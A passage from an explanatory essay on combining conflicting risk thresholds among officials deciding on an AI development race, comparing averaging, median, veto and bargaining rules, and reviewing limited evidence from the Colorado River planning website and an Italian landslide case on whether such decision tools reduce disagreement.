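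Averages also reward exaggeration. If the defence official claims to accept a 19 per cent risk and to need an eight-month lead, the ordinary average becomes 10 per cent and four months, exactly what that official wanted. The safety official cannot do the same on risk, because a ceiling cannot go below zero, and even claiming zero would lower the average by only half a point. On the ratio scale, the safety official has the advantage, and claiming a ceiling of 0.01 per cent would pull the combined figure down to about 0.3 per cent, which none of the policies meets in any scenario.

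With three or more parties, the median is harder to manipulate, because someone whose figure is already above it cannot raise it by naming a higher one. The median favours the people in the middle. If a third official wants a 5 per cent ceiling and a three-month lead, those become the median floors and safer racing wins. The parties may instead fight over who gets to name a figure.

If analysts use the strictest floor proposed for each outcome, every party gets a veto. When risk is the only outcome, this favours the most cautious party. When there is also a gap floor, each official imposes the requirement they care about most, and perhaps no policy will meet both floors in more than a few scenarios. Counting the scenarios in which a policy satisfies everyone gives the same result, because a policy satisfies everyone only when it meets the strictest version of each floor.

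The outcome of a bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the country keeps racing, the defence official already has the best available score and no reason to compromise, unless the safety official offers something in return, such as support for stricter export controls. If development has to stop until they agree, the country's lead shrinks with every month of delay, so the defence official has more reason to compromise. Bargaining favours whoever loses less by waiting, and that person's floor may be no more reasonable than the other's.

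None of these rules can reconcile two rival countries that each insist on the same lead, because the midpoint between their floors is parity.

### Do these methods change decisions?

The evidence is limited. The Swedish expert found the display of possible outcomes useful and said it helped to avoid floors that were too optimistic. But this was one person using a prototype alone, so the test didn't involve any disagreement about the floor.

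The Colorado River website has had much wider use. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 plans. The Bureau of Reclamation credits the website with a major role in shaping the reservoir rules in Maximum Operational Flexibility, one of the draft's options. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that a policy manager at the conservation group Western Resource Advocates helped craft parts of the same option. This is reasonable evidence that such tools help people design policies, though the agency is assessing its own project.

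There is less evidence that the website reduced disagreement. Negotiations between the seven states were still stalled when the agency published its draft in January 2026, more than two years after the launch, according to The Gentle Light's news summary *Colorado River management*. The talks might have gone worse without the website, but one river isn't enough to tell.

Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) says in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* that decision-support models have a "scattered record" in negotiations. She also warns that people who change their views during a group exercise typically revert when they return to their own organisations. An official who accepts a lower gap floor in a workshop may find that the ministry does not accept it.

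Linnerooth-Bayer describes a three-year process in an Italian town threatened by landslides, aimed at compromise rather than shared values. From 43 interviews, researchers identified three competing accounts of what caused the problem: industrial development, heavier rain and a shortage of money. Residents joined the group whose account they preferred, and each group designed a plan with technical experts. The groups then negotiated a package of measures. The case supports letting people keep their own views while they bargain. It does not test Lempert and Turner's calculations, which she thinks could have helped in the final negotiation.

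More analysis can make a dispute worse. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) quotes the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that opponents use science against each other until their experts cancel each other out and the more powerful side wins anyway. The safety official and the defence official could use a map of floors in the same way, each pointing to a cell that supports their favourite policy.
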